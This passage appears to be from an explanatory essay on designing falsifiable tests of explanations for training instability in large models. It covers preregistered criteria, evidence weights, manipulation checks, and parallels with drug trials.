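Before the large run, the team should write down what it will measure and which results would count against its explanation. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about what causes a model's fault is falsifiable only if it names a stable cause, predicts what an intervention will do, and comes with clear criteria for success and failure. They think many current claims about the insides of neural networks do not meet these conditions.

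Even "the loss diverged" needs a definition before the result is known. Zhang, Garg and colleagues counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps. By that rule, a run whose loss jumped and quickly recovered was stable. A team that chose its definition after seeing the result could call the same jump a failure of the fix or a harmless spike, depending on what it hoped to find.

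Eftekharizadeh went further, fixing every decision rule in advance and analysing each final test set only once. Eftekharizadeh also ruled out raising an intervention's strength until something happened, and kept separate development data for trying out alternatives. In a transfer test, the small and intermediate models can serve that purpose.

### What the checks are worth

The earlier calculation for gradient clipping used a 50% chance that all the auxiliary assumptions held, which gave a success a weight of 1.50 and a failure a weight of 1.37. Suppose that checking the code and tuning both versions properly raises that chance to 95%. The fix then has a 90.75% chance of working if the explanation is right and a 57.5% chance if it is wrong. A failure now has a weight of $0.425/0.0925$, or about 4.6, while a success has a weight of about 1.6.

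A narrower intervention helps where the checks don't. If it has just a 10% chance of working under the rival explanations, the weights are:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Broad fix, assumptions 50% likely to hold | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Broad fix, assumptions 95% likely to hold | 1.58 | 4.59 |
| Narrow fix, assumptions 50% likely to hold | 5.25 | 1.89 |
| Narrow fix, assumptions 95% likely to hold | 9.08 | 9.73 |

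Careful checking mainly makes failures more informative, and a narrow intervention mainly makes successes more informative. With both, a team that starts out 50% confident in its explanation ends up 90% confident after a success and 9% confident after a failure. With neither, it ends up 60% confident after a success and 42% confident after a failure, a change that hardly justifies the cost of a large run.

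A manipulation check also helps the team interpret a failure, a benefit the table leaves out. In the clipping example, the weight of 1.37 averages over two situations. The failure has a weight of 8 if everything worked as intended, but if something was broken, it has a weight of 1 and gives no evidence about the explanation. A team with a good check can tell which situation it is in.

### Drugs that never reached their target

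Drug developers face the same problem. A new drug usually has a rationale, for example that blocking a certain protein will slow a disease. If patients don't improve, the rationale may be wrong, or too little of the drug may have reached the protein.

Pfizer reviewed 44 of its programmes that had reached a decision point in Phase II, the stage at which companies first seriously test whether a drug benefits patients. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* dates the decisions to 2005–2009. According to Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, most failures came from a lack of efficacy, but in 43% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the drug's mechanism had been tested adequately.

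The reviewers looked for evidence that enough of the drug reached the right part of the body, that it bound to its target there, and that binding had the intended biological effect. They called these the "three pillars of survival". Of the 14 programmes with evidence of all three, 8 advanced to Phase III. None of the 12 with partial or no evidence did. The comparison doesn't prove that collecting the evidence made the difference, since a company may study its most promising drugs more thoroughly. But when a drug with all three pillars failed to help patients, the company had good reason to doubt the rationale for the drug.

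The pillars correspond closely to what the team should check about qk-layernorm: that the normalization runs in every layer, changes the queries and keys, and thereby keeps the logits small. Zhu warns that evidence of a biological effect doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit. Similarly, small logits don't guarantee stable training.

Many trials of Alzheimer's drugs were based on the idea that a protein fragment called amyloid-beta causes the disease. For most of the drugs that *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* examined, nobody had established that the drug engaged its target. The paper says the worst outcome of a large trial is that the drug has no benefit and the mechanism remains untested because nobody measured target engagement.

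A drug that acts on its target can still fail because of its dose or timing. Beta-blockers made heart failure worse in early use and became a standard treatment only after researchers spent years finding the right drugs, doses and patients. A failed trial therefore refutes a drug's rationale only for conditions like those in the trial, and the same is true of a failed transfer.

London and Kimmelman (2015) argue in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* that the most valuable product of drug development is information about diseases and how drugs act on them, and that well-designed trials with negative results provide a lot of it. They add that trials with too few participants or fatal design flaws are unlikely to produce useful information.

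They also describe a *winner's curse*. If researchers try many treatments in small studies and pursue the ones with the largest effects, some of those effects will be large by luck and will shrink in the next trial. A team that tries thirty fixes on a small model and transfers the best one should expect the same shrinkage. Repeating the small experiment with new random seeds before starting the large run can remove much of the doubt about whether the effect was luck.

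Outsiders often can't tell which failures were informative. London and Kimmelman cite a study of drugs that reached Phase III but were never licensed. It found published results for only 37% of the trials. In cancer trials, researchers fully published less than 40% of their analyses of how the drug acted on the body. Those analyses serve as manipulation checks, and without them a reader can't tell whether a trial refuted the drug's rationale or never tested it.

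### Cost, single runs and mechanisms that nobody can measure

Mechanistic studies are cheap compared with large drug trials. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* puts the median direct cost of one pivotal trial at about $19 million, and some cost as much as $346.8 million. An exploratory study of a drug's biological effects may need only six to ten participants. Similarly, recording attention logits takes little compute compared with training a large model, although fast attention code often doesn't store them, so engineers have to add a separate calculation.

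At full size, each sham intervention or induced failure needs its own run, so most teams will have to do them at intermediate sizes and keep the large run for the fix itself. They then have to assume that the fix's side effects don't change between the intermediate size and the full one, which is the same kind of assumption the transfer test was supposed to check.

Luck is hard to rule out with only one large run. In one of Zhang, Garg and colleagues' experiments, a 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of its training tokens were noise. Under those conditions, a useless fix would have an 85% chance of appearing to work in a single run. It would take 19 stable runs in a row to bring the chance of such luck below 5%. If 80% of runs diverged without the fix, two stable runs would be enough. A team that can do only one or two large runs should test its fix under conditions where the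 model almost always diverges without it.

Some explanations also name a mechanism that nobody knows how to measure, or that people measure in different ways. Lee and colleagues describe a feature inside a language model that seemed to control whether the model refused requests. Researchers had found the feature using chat-formatted text, and it did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. If a feature can lose its meaning between two kinds of text in one model, a team can't assume it keeps that meaning in a model a thousand times larger. A manipulation check on the feature might then measure the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

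A team that can't measure the mechanism can still choose an intervention that rival explanations predict will fail. A success would then be good evidence for the team's explanation, but after a failure the team couldn't tell whether the explanation was wrong or the intervention never affected the mechanism.
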